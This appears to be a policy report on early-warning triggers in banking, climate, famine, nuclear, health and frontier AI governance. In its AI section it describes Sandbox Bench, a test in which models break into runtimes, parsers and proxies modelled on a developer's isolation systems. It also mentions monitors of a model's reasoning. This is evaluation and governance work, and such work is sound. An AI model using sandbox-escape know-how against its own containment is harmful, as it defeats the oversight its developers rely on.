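Silicon Valley Bank's failure showed how little warning the capital ratios could give. At the end of 2022 the bank was well capitalised, with about $16 billion in equity. But it had bought long-term bonds when interest rates were low, and rates had since risen. The bonds it planned to hold until they matured had lost about $15 billion in value, nearly as much as its equity. The accounting rules let it disclose this loss in a note without deducting it from its capital. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

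When the bank failed, supervisors had 31 open findings of problems there, about three times as many as at similar banks. But unlike a low capital ratio, a finding didn't oblige anyone to act by a certain date.

Later reforms have addressed only part of this. In July 2023 regulators proposed that banks with at least $100 billion in assets deduct unrealised losses on bonds they might sell from their capital. The rule would have counted about $2.5 billion of Silicon Valley Bank's losses, but not the $15 billion on bonds the bank meant to keep. The Federal Reserve said in September 2024 that it would revise the wider package. That year GAO asked Congress to consider requiring triggers other than capital, thirteen years after first recommending that regulators look at them.

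The alert OpenAI's staff received two weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion was much like a supervisory finding, because no rule obliged them to stop the tests.

### Waiting ten years to confirm 1.5 °C

In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments agreed to try to limit global warming to 1.5 °C above pre-industrial levels. The agreement doesn't include a method for measuring this. Temperatures vary from year to year, partly because of El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific Ocean, so scientists usually average them over 20 years.

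A 20-year average best describes the middle of its period, so an average of the last 20 years confirms a crossing about ten years late. Richard Betts, a climate scientist at the Met Office and the University of Exeter, called this "a decade of otherwise preventable delay". If the world is warming by 0.25 °C a decade, warming will already be about 1.75 °C when the average reaches 1.5 °C.

A shorter average would show a crossing sooner but would be less reliable. Suppose long-term warming stayed at 1.4 °C and individual years varied around it with a standard deviation of 0.1 °C. About one year in six would exceed 1.5 °C by chance, and a ten-year period would have an 82 per cent chance of including at least one such year.

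*Approaching 1.5°C* (2024) argued that the measure should show a crossing immediately. The method that Betts, Belcher and colleagues, who wrote the paper, had proposed in 2023 combines observations from the past ten years with forecasts for the next ten. The average still covers 20 years, but the current year is now in the middle. The forecasts can be wrong, but they make up half of the average, so if they are 0.1 °C too low, the result is only 0.05 °C too low.

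The World Meteorological Organization used the method alongside others in its report on 2024, the first calendar year above 1.5 °C. That year was about 1.55 °C warmer than pre-industrial times, but the organisation put long-term warming at 1.34 to 1.41 °C. It could therefore say, without waiting until the 2030s, that the world had not yet crossed the limit. Governments have not adopted the method as the official test.

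Two studies published in February 2025 examined what one hot year implies about long-term warming. Emanuele Bevacqua and colleagues found that, without very stringent emissions cuts, the first single year above 1.5 °C falls within the first 20-year period whose average reaches 1.5 °C. That would put the long-term crossing within about ten years of 2024, the first such year. Alex Cannon found that in climate models, the long-term crossing had usually happened before a run of 12 consecutive months above 1.5 °C occurred. The world completed such a run in June 2024.

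*An early warning of the risks of crossing global warming thresholds*, a preprint, is more cautious. It finds that a single year above 1.5 °C could come up to 12 years before the long-term crossing, but that three such years would make it very likely (at least 90 per cent) that human-caused warming had reached the limit. A single year above 1.5 °C is therefore weak evidence of a crossing, though it is a good reason to prepare. Requiring three such years is a sensible compromise, because it is much faster than waiting for a 20-year average and one unusual El Niño can't trigger it.

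One of OpenAI's conditions for Critical self-improvement requires months of faster progress. Forecasts could also shorten that wait, and Anthropic has already relied on them for its own AI research threshold.

### The case for strict conditions

The main argument for strict conditions is that people are more likely to believe a declaration if it is hard to make. If the IPC declared famines wrongly, donors might ignore the next declaration. They would also have sent scarce money to the wrong place. Sudan's 2025 humanitarian appeal received only 38.7 per cent of the money requested.

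The committee does reject weak cases. In November 2025 its analysts proposed a famine classification for Sudan's Western Nuba Mountains, but the committee didn't find this plausible and recommended Phase 4 instead, with a warning about the risk of famine. Rejecting weak cases gives the committee more authority when it confirms a famine.

Looser evidence is also easier to dispute. Israel rejected the Gaza finding, and *Systematic distortions in 25 August IPC Gaza report* (2025), by Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and COGAT, the military agency that coordinates aid to Gaza, objected in particular to the measure of child malnutrition. The finding relied on upper-arm circumference, with a threshold of 15 per cent, instead of weight for height. The IPC's definition allows this if there is also evidence that the causes of malnutrition are rapidly getting worse. But that requires a further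 judgement, and so does deciding that deaths have probably reached the threshold. Full surveys would have left the committee with fewer judgements to defend.

Declaring a crossing too early can also cause problems in banking and climate policy. Closing a bank that would have recovered destroys value and may frighten depositors at other banks. If scientists had announced in 2024 that the world had permanently passed 1.5 °C, and the next few years had been cooler, they would have had to retract the claim.

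How much this justifies waiting depends on how much harm a false declaration would do. Suppose that declaring a famine a month earlier would save 10,000 lives if the famine is real, and that a false declaration would lead to 20,000 deaths by weakening the response to a later famine. The earlier formula for acting under uncertainty implies that the committee should declare once the probability of famine exceeds 20,000 / 30,000, or about 67 per cent, which is high but well short of proof. If a risk warning would save as many lives and a mistaken one would lead to only 1,000 deaths, the cut-off falls to about 9 per cent.

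The credibility argument is therefore much stronger for the formal declaration than for the first response. Donors can pay for food after a warning and let the committee decide later whether to declare a famine. AI developers can also act before a formal decision, as OpenAI did when it tightened its controls on Astra before the designation. But the 2010 warnings about Somalia came with no funding, so an early trigger needs an obligation to act as well as a lower standard of proof.

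## How do nuclear and public health rules trigger before the harm?

Some nuclear and public health rules require people to act on warning signs before anyone has shown that harm is occurring. US nuclear plants must declare an emergency when instruments show that the barriers around the fuel are failing, even if no radiation has escaped. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, bases how soon inspectors must notice a diversion on how long the state would need to make a bomb. Under the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, governments must report an outbreak that meets two of four criteria. All three can still trigger late, usually because nobody has seen the signs.

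### Reactors: two barriers lost and a third in danger

The NRC's *Emergency Action Level Development* describes the triggers for reactor emergencies as "pre-determined, site-specific, observable". They apply once something has gone wrong at a plant, whereas the core damage frequency describes how often core damage should happen. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Development of Emergency Action Levels for Non-Passive Reactors* (2012), industry guidance that the NRC endorsed, sets out four classes of emergency. The lowest, an unusual event, mainly gets staff ready to respond. The higher classes, in ascending order, are the alert, the site area emergency and the general emergency.

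Three barriers separate the fuel from the public: the metal tubes around the fuel (the cladding), the vessel and pipes that hold the cooling water, and the containment building. Staff rate each barrier as intact, potentially lost or lost, using readings that the plant has chosen in advance. The ratings determine the class:

- **Alert:** loss or potential loss of either the cladding or the cooling system.
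- **Site area emergency:** loss or potential loss of any two barriers.
- **General emergency:** loss of any two barriers, and loss or potential loss of the third.

Suppose a pipe breaks in a pressurised-water reactor, the most common type. If the leak is large enough to require the emergency pumps, the cooling system counts as lost and staff declare an alert. If the pumps fail and the temperature at the top of the core passes about 370°C, the cladding counts as potentially lost and staff declare a site area emergency. At about 650°C the cladding counts as lost, but the emergency class stays the same because the containment is sound. If staff then can't restore cooling within 15 minutes, the containment counts as potentially lost, because a melting core could damage it. Staff must then declare a general emergency, even though the containment is still intact and radiation levels outside may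 be normal.

Three barriers with three possible ratings each give 27 combinations. Four of these require a general emergency, and another 16 require a site area emergency. If a general emergency required the loss of all three barriers, only one combination would qualify. In the other three, the last barrier is in danger but still holding, so there may be time to move people.

A release can also put a plant in the top class, general emergency, which staff must declare if someone at the site boundary could receive a dose of 10 millisieverts, roughly three years of natural background radiation. They must declare a site area emergency at a tenth of that dose and an alert at a hundredth. Plants calculate in advance which radiation monitor readings correspond to these doses, so staff can act before they have modelled how the wind will carry the release. When the industry drafted a newer edition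 of its guidance, NRC staff asked it to restore these precalculated readings.

Staff have 15 minutes to declare an emergency once the readings are available, and another 15 to notify state and local authorities. In a general emergency they must also recommend protective action, such as evacuation. The person in charge of the response at the plant makes the declaration and doesn't need approval from head office.

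### How the reactor scheme has performed

The NRC introduced the four classes after the Three Mile Island accident. The accident began at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, but the plant didn't declare a general emergency until 7.24 a.m., when the core was already badly damaged. American plants have since declared a general emergency, the top class, only in exercises. The NRC expects staff to get at least 90 per cent of their classifications, notifications and recommendations right and on time, and most of these are made in drills. Meeting that target shows that staff can follow the scheme, but not that the chosen readings would give enough warning in a real meltdown.

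Lower emergency classes have been tested in real events. On 20 March 1990, a truck at the Vogtle plant in Georgia hit a support for a power line, and one reactor's safety systems lost all power. The reactor was already shut down for refuelling. One of its backup generators was out of service, and the other failed to keep running. After 20 minutes, staff declared a site area emergency under a rule about loss of power. They restored power 16 minutes later. The cooling water had warmed from about 32°C to 58°C, well below boiling, and no radiation escaped. The scheme triggered before any harm, but the power cut had disabled the control room's main link to local authorities, and some of them were notified late.

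The scheme also produces false alarms. According to NRC's *Emergency Preparedness Program Frequently Asked Questions*, low water in a reactor that is shut down could lead to a site area or general emergency being declared even if sprays were keeping the core cool. Evacuating a town unnecessarily can injure or kill people, especially hospital patients. The industry's guidance therefore includes procedures for downgrading declarations and for retracting false alarms, which a plant can do within hours, although it can't undo a late evacuation.

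A more serious weakness is that accidents can disable instruments. At Fukushima in 2011, flooding cut the power to gauges as well as pumps. At 4.45 p.m. the plant's owner, TEPCO, told the government that it couldn't confirm water was reaching two of the reactors, and rightly treated the missing reading as an emergency. But the prime minister didn't declare a nuclear emergency until 7.03 p.m. The NRC afterwards ordered American plants to install two water gauges, each with independent power, in every pool of used fuel. The Nuclear Energy Institute's guidance added three triggers based on these gauges.

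### Safeguards: how long would it take to build the bomb?

The IAEA works backwards from the harm. It first estimates the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". The figure allows for material lost during manufacture. The agency then estimates the conversion time, the time a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. Inspectors' deadlines depend on this estimate.

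| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Pure compounds of either | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

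Highly enriched uranium is at least 20 per cent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Inspectors visit more often where the material is closer to being usable in a weapon. They count and measure it, check seals and review camera recordings. Under the timing requirement, these inspections count as tests, and the IAEA has chosen the gap between them to suit the time available before the harm. AI companies that test every six months haven't shown that six months is short enough.

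The IAEA's schedule leaves almost no time for a response. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the agency's principle that detection time should correspond approximately to conversion time. If both are three months, inspectors may discover a diversion on the day the parts are finished, leaving governments no time to negotiate or impose sanctions. If governments need two months to respond, inspectors have to find the diversion within the first.

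For metal, the IAEA's one-month detection goal is longer than the conversion time. A state that diverted plutonium metal just after an inspection could have bomb parts in ten days, and the IAEA could still meet its goal by noticing the diversion about three weeks after that.

The agency's assumptions partly make up for this. Its estimates are for a state that already has every secret facility it needs, has practised the process with substitute materials, and has built and tested the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. Few states would be that well prepared, so most would take longer, and building the facilities might attract attention. But a state planning to divert material is the one most likely to have prepared, and it is hard to say how much margin the assumptions leave.

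The same document says the IAEA may accept longer detection times in a state where it has concluded there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity. This frees inspectors' time for places that worry them more, but it also makes the deadline depend on an earlier judgement that could be wrong.

### How much missing plutonium can inspectors detect?

No plant can measure its plutonium exactly, so inspectors must decide how large a discrepancy should trigger an alarm. The IAEA normally accepts a false-alarm probability of 5 per cent or less. It has planned for a 90 per cent (high), 50 per cent (medium) or 20 per cent (low) probability of detecting the loss of a significant quantity.

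Suppose that measurement error follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. To keep false alarms at 5 per cent, inspectors set the alarm at 1.645σ. For a 90 per cent chance of exceeding that level, the true loss has to be another 1.28σ larger:

smallest loss detected with 90 per cent probability = 1.645σ + 1.28σ ≈ 2.93σ.

Inspectors can detect a loss of 8 kg this reliably only if σ is no more than about 2.7 kg. That is realistic for a small store. But a large reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used fuel, might handle 8,000 kg a year. If σ were 1 per cent of that, or 80 kg, inspectors using an annual balance could reliably detect only losses of about 234 kg (29 significant quantities) or more.

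Checking monthly helps because the plant would handle only about 667 kg between checks, so σ would fall to about 6.7 kg and the smallest detectable loss to about 20 kg. But someone who took 0.7 kg a month would have a significant quantity within a year, and each month's loss would be only a tenth of σ. Monthly checks also bring more false alarms. If each check has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, a plant has a 46 per cent chance of at least one a year. The IAEA therefore has to investigate discrepancies before it accuses anyone, which takes up some of the time that early detection was meant to save. It also uses cameras and seals, partly because weighing and sampling aren't enough on their own.

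Critics also think the significant quantities are too large. The Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium. In 1995 Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine, of the Natural Resources Defense Council, argued that a skilled state could make a low-yield bomb with about 1 kg, and proposed cutting the quantities to an eighth. They had a good case on the physics, and a 1 kg goal would reflect the danger more accurately. But it wouldn't make losses any easier to detect, and at a large plant inspectors already can't detect the loss of 8 kg from measurements alone.

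Deadlines don't work if inspectors can't get in. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent in June 2025, when Israel and then the United States attacked its nuclear sites. This was about ten significant quantities. Inspectors lost access to the uranium, which they should have verified every month, and in November 2025, five months later, the agency described its verification as long overdue.

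### Health: two signs out of four

The International Health Regulations use a lower standard for reporting an outbreak than for declaring an international emergency. The current text, in World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies* (2024), requires governments to report a single case of smallpox, wild polio, a new type of human influenza or SARS. That is an existential condition. For other diseases, and for illnesses with no known cause, officials answer four questions:

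- Is the impact on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of the assessment. Officials can answer yes to the first question even if "no or very few" people have fallen ill, provided the risk is significant. They can answer yes to the fourth if foreign media have requested information.

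A partial condition suits the early days of an outbreak, when officials know little. If all four signs are present and officials have an independent 60 per cent chance of recognising each, they will recognise at least two 82 per cent of the time, but all four only 13 per cent of the time.

After a country notifies WHO of an event, the director-general decides whether it is a "public health emergency of international concern". To qualify, the event must be extraordinary, put other countries at risk through the spread of disease and potentially require a coordinated response. The formal recommendations that follow are "non-binding advice". Governments therefore have a much stronger duty to report events early than to act on what others report.

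### The "pandemic emergency"

The 2024 amendments added a higher level, the pandemic emergency. To qualify, an international emergency must be caused by a communicable disease and meet four conditions:

- it has spread widely across several countries and inside them, or is at high risk of doing so,
- it is overwhelming those countries' health systems, or is at high risk of doing so,
- it is seriously disrupting society or the economy, or is at high risk of doing so, and
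- it calls for fast, fair and closely coordinated international action that involves every part of government and society.

Like a famine declaration, this requires every condition to hold. But WHO needn't wait for hospitals to fill up, because the first three conditions require only a high risk. The definition is also easier to meet than it might seem, because each risk is judged separately. If each of the three outcomes had a 70 per cent chance of happening, and they were independent, all three would happen only 34 per cent of the time, but WHO could still find a high risk of each. In practice the three tend to occur together, so the chance of all three would be higher.

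Like "risk of famine", "high risk" has no stated probability, so it could mean 30 or 80 per cent. The new level also does little for early warning because it sits above the existing one. Negotiators discussed an "early action alert" below the existing level but left it out of the final text.

WHO first applied the definition in May 2026, to an outbreak of Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) declared an international emergency but found that the outbreak didn't meet the criteria for a pandemic emergency. WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) reached the same conclusion in August. By 17 November there had been 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths in Congo, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Kenya and Nigeria had also reported cases, but neither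 had new ones, and both had started the countdown to declaring their outbreaks over. So far the decision looks right, because the definition distinguishes a terrible outbreak in one country from wide spread in several, and this outbreak has been the former.

### A two-day decision after months of spread

WHO's director-general declared the 2026 emergency on 17 May, two days after Congo confirmed the outbreak. Health Policy Watch's *Ebola Outbreak Is A Deadly Regional Threat* reports that no director-general had ever declared an emergency before convening the expert committee, which met two days later and agreed. The declaration took about 138 days in the West African outbreak of 2014 and about 350 days in the Congolese outbreak that began in 2018.

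However, genetic evidence indicates that the virus had been spreading since February, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *WHO says Congo's fast-moving Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared* (2026). At least 78 days passed between the start of the outbreak and the declaration, and the formal decision took two of those days. Health workers had mistaken early cases for malaria or typhoid. The most widely available Ebola tests in Congo don't reliably detect this species of the virus, and samples had to be sent to the capital. When Congo announced the outbreak, it already had 246 suspected cases, about five times as many as West Africa had at the same stage, according to Think Global Health's *Charting Ebola Responses* (2026).

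The two-of-four test could have triggered before the laboratory result. According to WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Ebola Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak*, WHO received an alert on 5 May about an unknown illness with high mortality, including four health workers who had died within four days. Deaths among health workers suggest a serious impact, and an unknown cause makes an event unusual. There had also been unexplained reports of Ebola-like illness in March. Response teams went to investigate, but officials waited ten days for confirmation before telling the public. A false announcement would have wasted money and damaged trust, but officials could have warned the public about an unidentified disease without calling it Ebola.

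An early declaration doesn't guarantee an early response. WHO declared an emergency over Covid-19 on 30 January 2020, when countries outside China had reported fewer than 100 cases, but many governments did little until March. WHO's 2022 declaration over mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox, brought vaccines to wealthy countries but not to Congo, where the disease was most common. Els Torreele, who wrote a report on mpox for the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, said that alarm bells were ringing by 2023, "but nobody was really listening until August 2024", when WHO declared a second emergency (Cullinan, 2026, *Declaring A Health Emergency Is A 'Signal Of Failure'*).

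Helen Clark, the panel's co-chair, said that by the time of a declaration "we're already acting too late for so many people", which is a fair criticism of relying on the declaration as the main trigger. The panel would rather spend money on local clinics and research before outbreaks start. Better clinics would also let officials apply the existing test sooner, because they can't answer its four questions about patients nobody has diagnosed.

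### What the three designs share

All three rely on signs people can observe, and none requires proof that the final harm has occurred. They differ most in how their deadlines relate to that harm.

| Feature | Reactor emergencies | Nuclear safeguards | Health regulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observable signs | Temperatures, water levels, radiation | Measured stocks, seals, camera recordings | Unusual illness, deaths, links to other countries |
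| Partial condition | Two barriers lost, the third in danger | One significant quantity missing from a larger stock | Two criteria out of four |
| Levels | Four classes | Three deadlines, depending on the material | Notification, international emergency, pandemic emergency |
| Deadline | 15 minutes to declare, 15 more to notify | One month, three months or one year | 24 hours after assessment |

Only the safeguards deadlines come directly from an estimate of the time before harm. The reactor deadlines are short because people near the plant may need hours to leave. The 24-hour rule for outbreaks is the same however fast the disease spreads, and the 24 hours start only after officials have assessed the event. Another rule gives officials 48 hours to assess urgent reports, but no deadline applies until someone reports the outbreak.

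That omission matters much more than the length of the deadline. If cases double every two weeks, taking one more day to decide adds about 5 per cent to the number of cases, while missing the outbreak for 78 days multiplies it nearly fiftyfold. By contrast, instruments monitor reactors continuously, so someone can see a warning sign soon after it appears.

Partial conditions help when the missing evidence is scattered. They help much less when one cause hides all the signs, as the power cut did at Fukushima and the lack of a suitable test did in Congo. The remedy is to treat a prolonged loss of information as a sign itself, as TEPCO did. The IAEA also rechecks nuclear material when a seal breaks or a camera fails, without first showing that any material is missing.

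Having several levels lets people take minor precautions early and save drastic ones for stronger evidence. A reactor alert brings in extra staff and requires no action from the public, so the shift supervisor has little reason to hesitate. The levels work less well when money and attention arrive only at the highest level, as happened with mpox. A country that reports an outbreak may also lose trade and tourism well before it receives any help, which gives its government a reason to delay the assessment that starts the 24-hour deadline for reporting.

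## Which early indicators could trigger AI safeguards, and how well do they predict?

Reactor staff can declare an emergency when a temperature passes a set value, because engineers know roughly what happens next. AI developers have no indicator they understand as well. Since 2024, researchers, companies and lawmakers have proposed several, including scores on tests of dangerous abilities and the amount of computing power used in training. The indicators available earliest tend to be the least informative about any particular danger.

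### What the proposals measure

In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky proposed a set of "tripwire capabilities", abilities that would oblige a developer to adopt strong and possibly costly safeguards. One example is the ability to advise someone with little expertise well enough that they could make and release a biological weapon. Karnofsky also sketched demanding tests for these abilities, called limit evals. A tripwire is the dangerous ability itself, or something very close to it, so it gives little warning unless testers also use easier tests.

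Google DeepMind uses easier tests of this kind, called early-warning evaluations, for its alert thresholds. In 2025 its Gemini 2.5 Pro model reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks without reaching the dangerous level. The company responded by planning more frequent tests and speeding up its work on safeguards, which is the kind of response an early indicator should prompt.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, published a framework in 2025 that sets two lines for each risk. Under it, developers should strengthen safeguards and control deployment when a model crosses the yellow line, an early warning, and suspend development or deployment when it crosses the red line. When the laboratory tested recent models that year, none had crossed a red line, but most had crossed the yellow line for persuasion.

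SaferAI's proposal pairs each key risk indicator with a key control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work. For example, a company might promise that once a model solves half of a set of hacking tasks, its safeguards will stop 99 per cent of expert attempts to misuse it. The pairing is useful because a trigger achieves nothing if the safeguards don't work.

Lawmakers have mostly chosen training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, as the indicator. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and California's Senate Bill 53 covers models above 10²⁶. A developer can work out this number before training starts, when there is no finished model to test. But better methods let companies build stronger models with less compute. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*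 (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had each used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including models that advanced the frontier. California's count includes later fine-tuning, so some of these models might still exceed the threshold, but a fixed number no longer separates the most capable models from the rest.

| Indicator | When a developer can first measure it | Level that triggers action |
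|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's tripwires | When a trained model is ready to test | Described in words |
| Google DeepMind's alert thresholds | When a trained model is ready to test | Below the dangerous level, by an unpublished margin |
| Shanghai and Concordia yellow lines | When a trained model is ready to test | Set separately for each risk |
| SaferAI's key risk indicators | Depends on the indicator | A number the company sets in advance |
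| Training compute | Before training | 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations |
| Perplexity | During the first stage of training | Not yet proposed |

### Perplexity, a limit without a number

OpenAI's chief scientist proposed the last indicator in the table on 22 November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads one token at a time (a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to every possible next token. Log-perplexity is the model's average surprise at the tokens that actually follow:

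log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of log p over all N tokens,

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower is better. With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69, or a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Developers measure this on unseen text after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Researchers also call it pretraining loss.

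Pachocki proposed that developers promise not to cross "common limits", based on perplexity "and other measurements", until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. One possible milestone was a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Pachocki expected further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, but didn't propose any figure as the limit.

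OpenAI's chief executive and president supported the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that their post also lacked a first limit, and didn't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is accurate for now, since a limit without a number can't trigger. But OpenAI staff had already said they weren't making a specific proposal, and other companies may be more willing to negotiate a number than to accept one from a competitor.

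The main advantage of perplexity is that it can be measured early. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to the proposal, agrees that it can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A developer could therefore be warned before the later stages of training, well before anyone tests the finished model for dangerous abilities. Using perplexity also doesn't require guessing which danger will come first. Pachocki didn't know what the next capabilities would be and thought current tests might not cover them.

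Scores are harder to compare across companies, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total surprise of 700. If one company's software splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other's splits it into 1,300, the first model scores 0.70 per token and the second scores 0.54, which seems much better. Davidmanheim notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so an unadjusted limit would restrict Anthropic first.

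*The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, which compared 19 models, found that such differences can change perplexity by up to 21.6 per cent. That is about 0.2 in log-perplexity, ten times the width of Pachocki's window. The problem is easy to fix, for example by dividing the total surprise by the number of characters instead of tokens, but companies would have to agree on the method and the test text before agreeing on a limit.

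### Does perplexity track danger?

The record so far is mixed. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a commentary by Mowshowitz on Don't Worry About the Vase, reports that OpenAI's perplexity figures show little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, followed by a large improvement up to GPT-6.2. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the curve's shape was a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that it used little unseen text. Mowshowitz doubted that this explained the pattern.

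Models improved a great deal while perplexity stayed flat, mainly because of reinforcement learning after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a combined measure of capability. Perplexity can also rank models in the wrong order. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's reply, says that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so a limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

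Perplexity also tracks dangerous abilities poorly. GPT-4.5 had about the same perplexity as GPT-5.5, whose Instant version OpenAI treated as High in both cybersecurity and biology. Yet even o3, which was more capable than GPT-4.5, did not reach High in any of OpenAI's three categories in April 2025. A perplexity limit strict enough to stop GPT-5.5 would have stopped GPT-4.5, a much less dangerous model, more than a year earlier.

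In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured this gap for 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Perplexity and release date together explained 90 per cent of the variation in their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. At a fixed perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models. If the same held elsewhere, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress.

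The cap might do even less at the leading companies. OpenAI released GPT-4o and o3 less than a year apart. At Ivanov's rate, the 22-point difference between them would take more than three years, if the two scales are comparable. Reinforcement learning on reasoning was new then, so the next gains may be smaller, but a cap would give companies a strong reason to look for more such gains.

The recent fall in perplexity coincided with greater danger. It began with GPT-5.3, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity. Someone watching perplexity in early 2026 would have had good reason to prepare, even without knowing what to prepare for. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, objected that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of perplexity. That is a serious problem for anyone choosing a permanent limit, but a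 company needs much less precision to decide to test a model more thoroughly.

### How far below the danger level?

An early indicator needs a trigger level, and the growth rate of the indicator determines where it belongs. Suppose an indicator doubles every d months, and that testing and installing safeguards takes L months in total. It will then double L/d times during the delay, so

trigger level = danger level × 2^(−L/d).

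With d = 4 and L = 6, the indicator doubles one and a half times, so the trigger should be set at about 35 per cent of the danger level. If a model became dangerous once it could complete hacking tasks that take a human expert 100 hours, the company would have to act when the model could complete tasks that take the expert about 35 hours.

A company that tests every two months, takes a month to run the tests and decide, and needs three months to install safeguards has an L of six months. If it prepared the safeguards in advance, L would fall to three months and the trigger could rise to 59 per cent, which would reduce false alarms.

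The result depends heavily on d. If a company places the trigger at 35 per cent because it expects the indicator to double every four months, it will get more or less warning than it planned:

| True doubling time | Correct trigger for six months' warning | Actual warning from a trigger at 35% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 12.5% | 3 months |
| 3 months | 25% | 4.5 months |
| 4 months | 35% | 6 months |
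| 5 months | 44% | 7.5 months |
| 8 months | 59% | 12 months |

The actual warning is the intended warning, L, multiplied by the true doubling time and divided by the assumed one. Errors of this size are realistic. METR estimated in 2025 that the length of the software tasks AI models could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but closer to every four months in 2024 and 2025. A company that wanted six months' warning and relied on the longer record would have set its trigger at 55 per cent of the danger level and had about three and a half months.

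An error in the danger level matters just as much. If the model becomes dangerous at half the expected level, the company loses one doubling time, which is four of its six months. Since nobody knows either number precisely, a careful company would use the fastest plausible growth rate and the lowest plausible danger level.

For log-perplexity, which falls as models improve, the company would multiply the monthly fall by L and add the result to the danger level. If the danger level were 0.69, the monthly fall 0.01 and L 6, the trigger would be 0.75. But OpenAI's models showed almost no fall between 2023 and 2025, so someone who estimated the rate from them would have set the trigger almost exactly at the danger level, shortly before perplexity dropped.

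### Smooth trends and sudden jumps

Long-run trends in AI capability can look smooth. METR's measure of task length has followed a fairly steady curve over several years and many models. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in late 2025 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete doubled about every eight months. These trends are useful for planning, but a company has to decide about one model at a time, and an individual model can be far above the trend.

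The institute measured the longest mathematics problems, in human working time, that a model could solve without writing down its reasoning. The result was 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released roughly two months later. That increase is just over three doublings, which would take about a year at one doubling every four months. The institute cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training.

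The size of a jump also depends on the test. Astra solved 1.4 times as many tasks as Sol on SRE-Bench, where Sol already did well, 2.5 times as many on FrontierCyber, and ten times as many on Sandbox Bench.

Sandbox Bench has 22 targets, modelled on components of OpenAI's internal systems. Five are runtimes (software that runs other programs), fourteen are parsers (software that reads files), and three are proxies that control what an isolated machine can send out. The model gets the source code and has to break in and recover hidden text. Sol succeeded against only one target, a runtime. Astra succeeded against four runtimes, five parsers and one proxy.

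Suppose OpenAI had decided beforehand that 10 successes out of 22 was the danger level, and had set the trigger at 35 per cent of that level, rounded up to four successes. Sol would have been well below the trigger and the next model would have reached the danger level, so the company would have had no warning. Sol would have set off the trigger only if it had been set at a single success, which is an existential condition.

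Even that would have worked only if OpenAI had run the test on Sol first, and Sandbox Bench was new when OpenAI reported Astra's results. With only 22 targets, the scores are also imprecise. Sol's one success is compatible with a true success rate of about 0.1 to 23 per cent, and Astra's ten with a rate of 24 to 68 per cent. The jump was probably real, since two equally capable models would differ this much only about 0.4 per cent of the time, but nobody could have extrapolated a trend from Sol's score.

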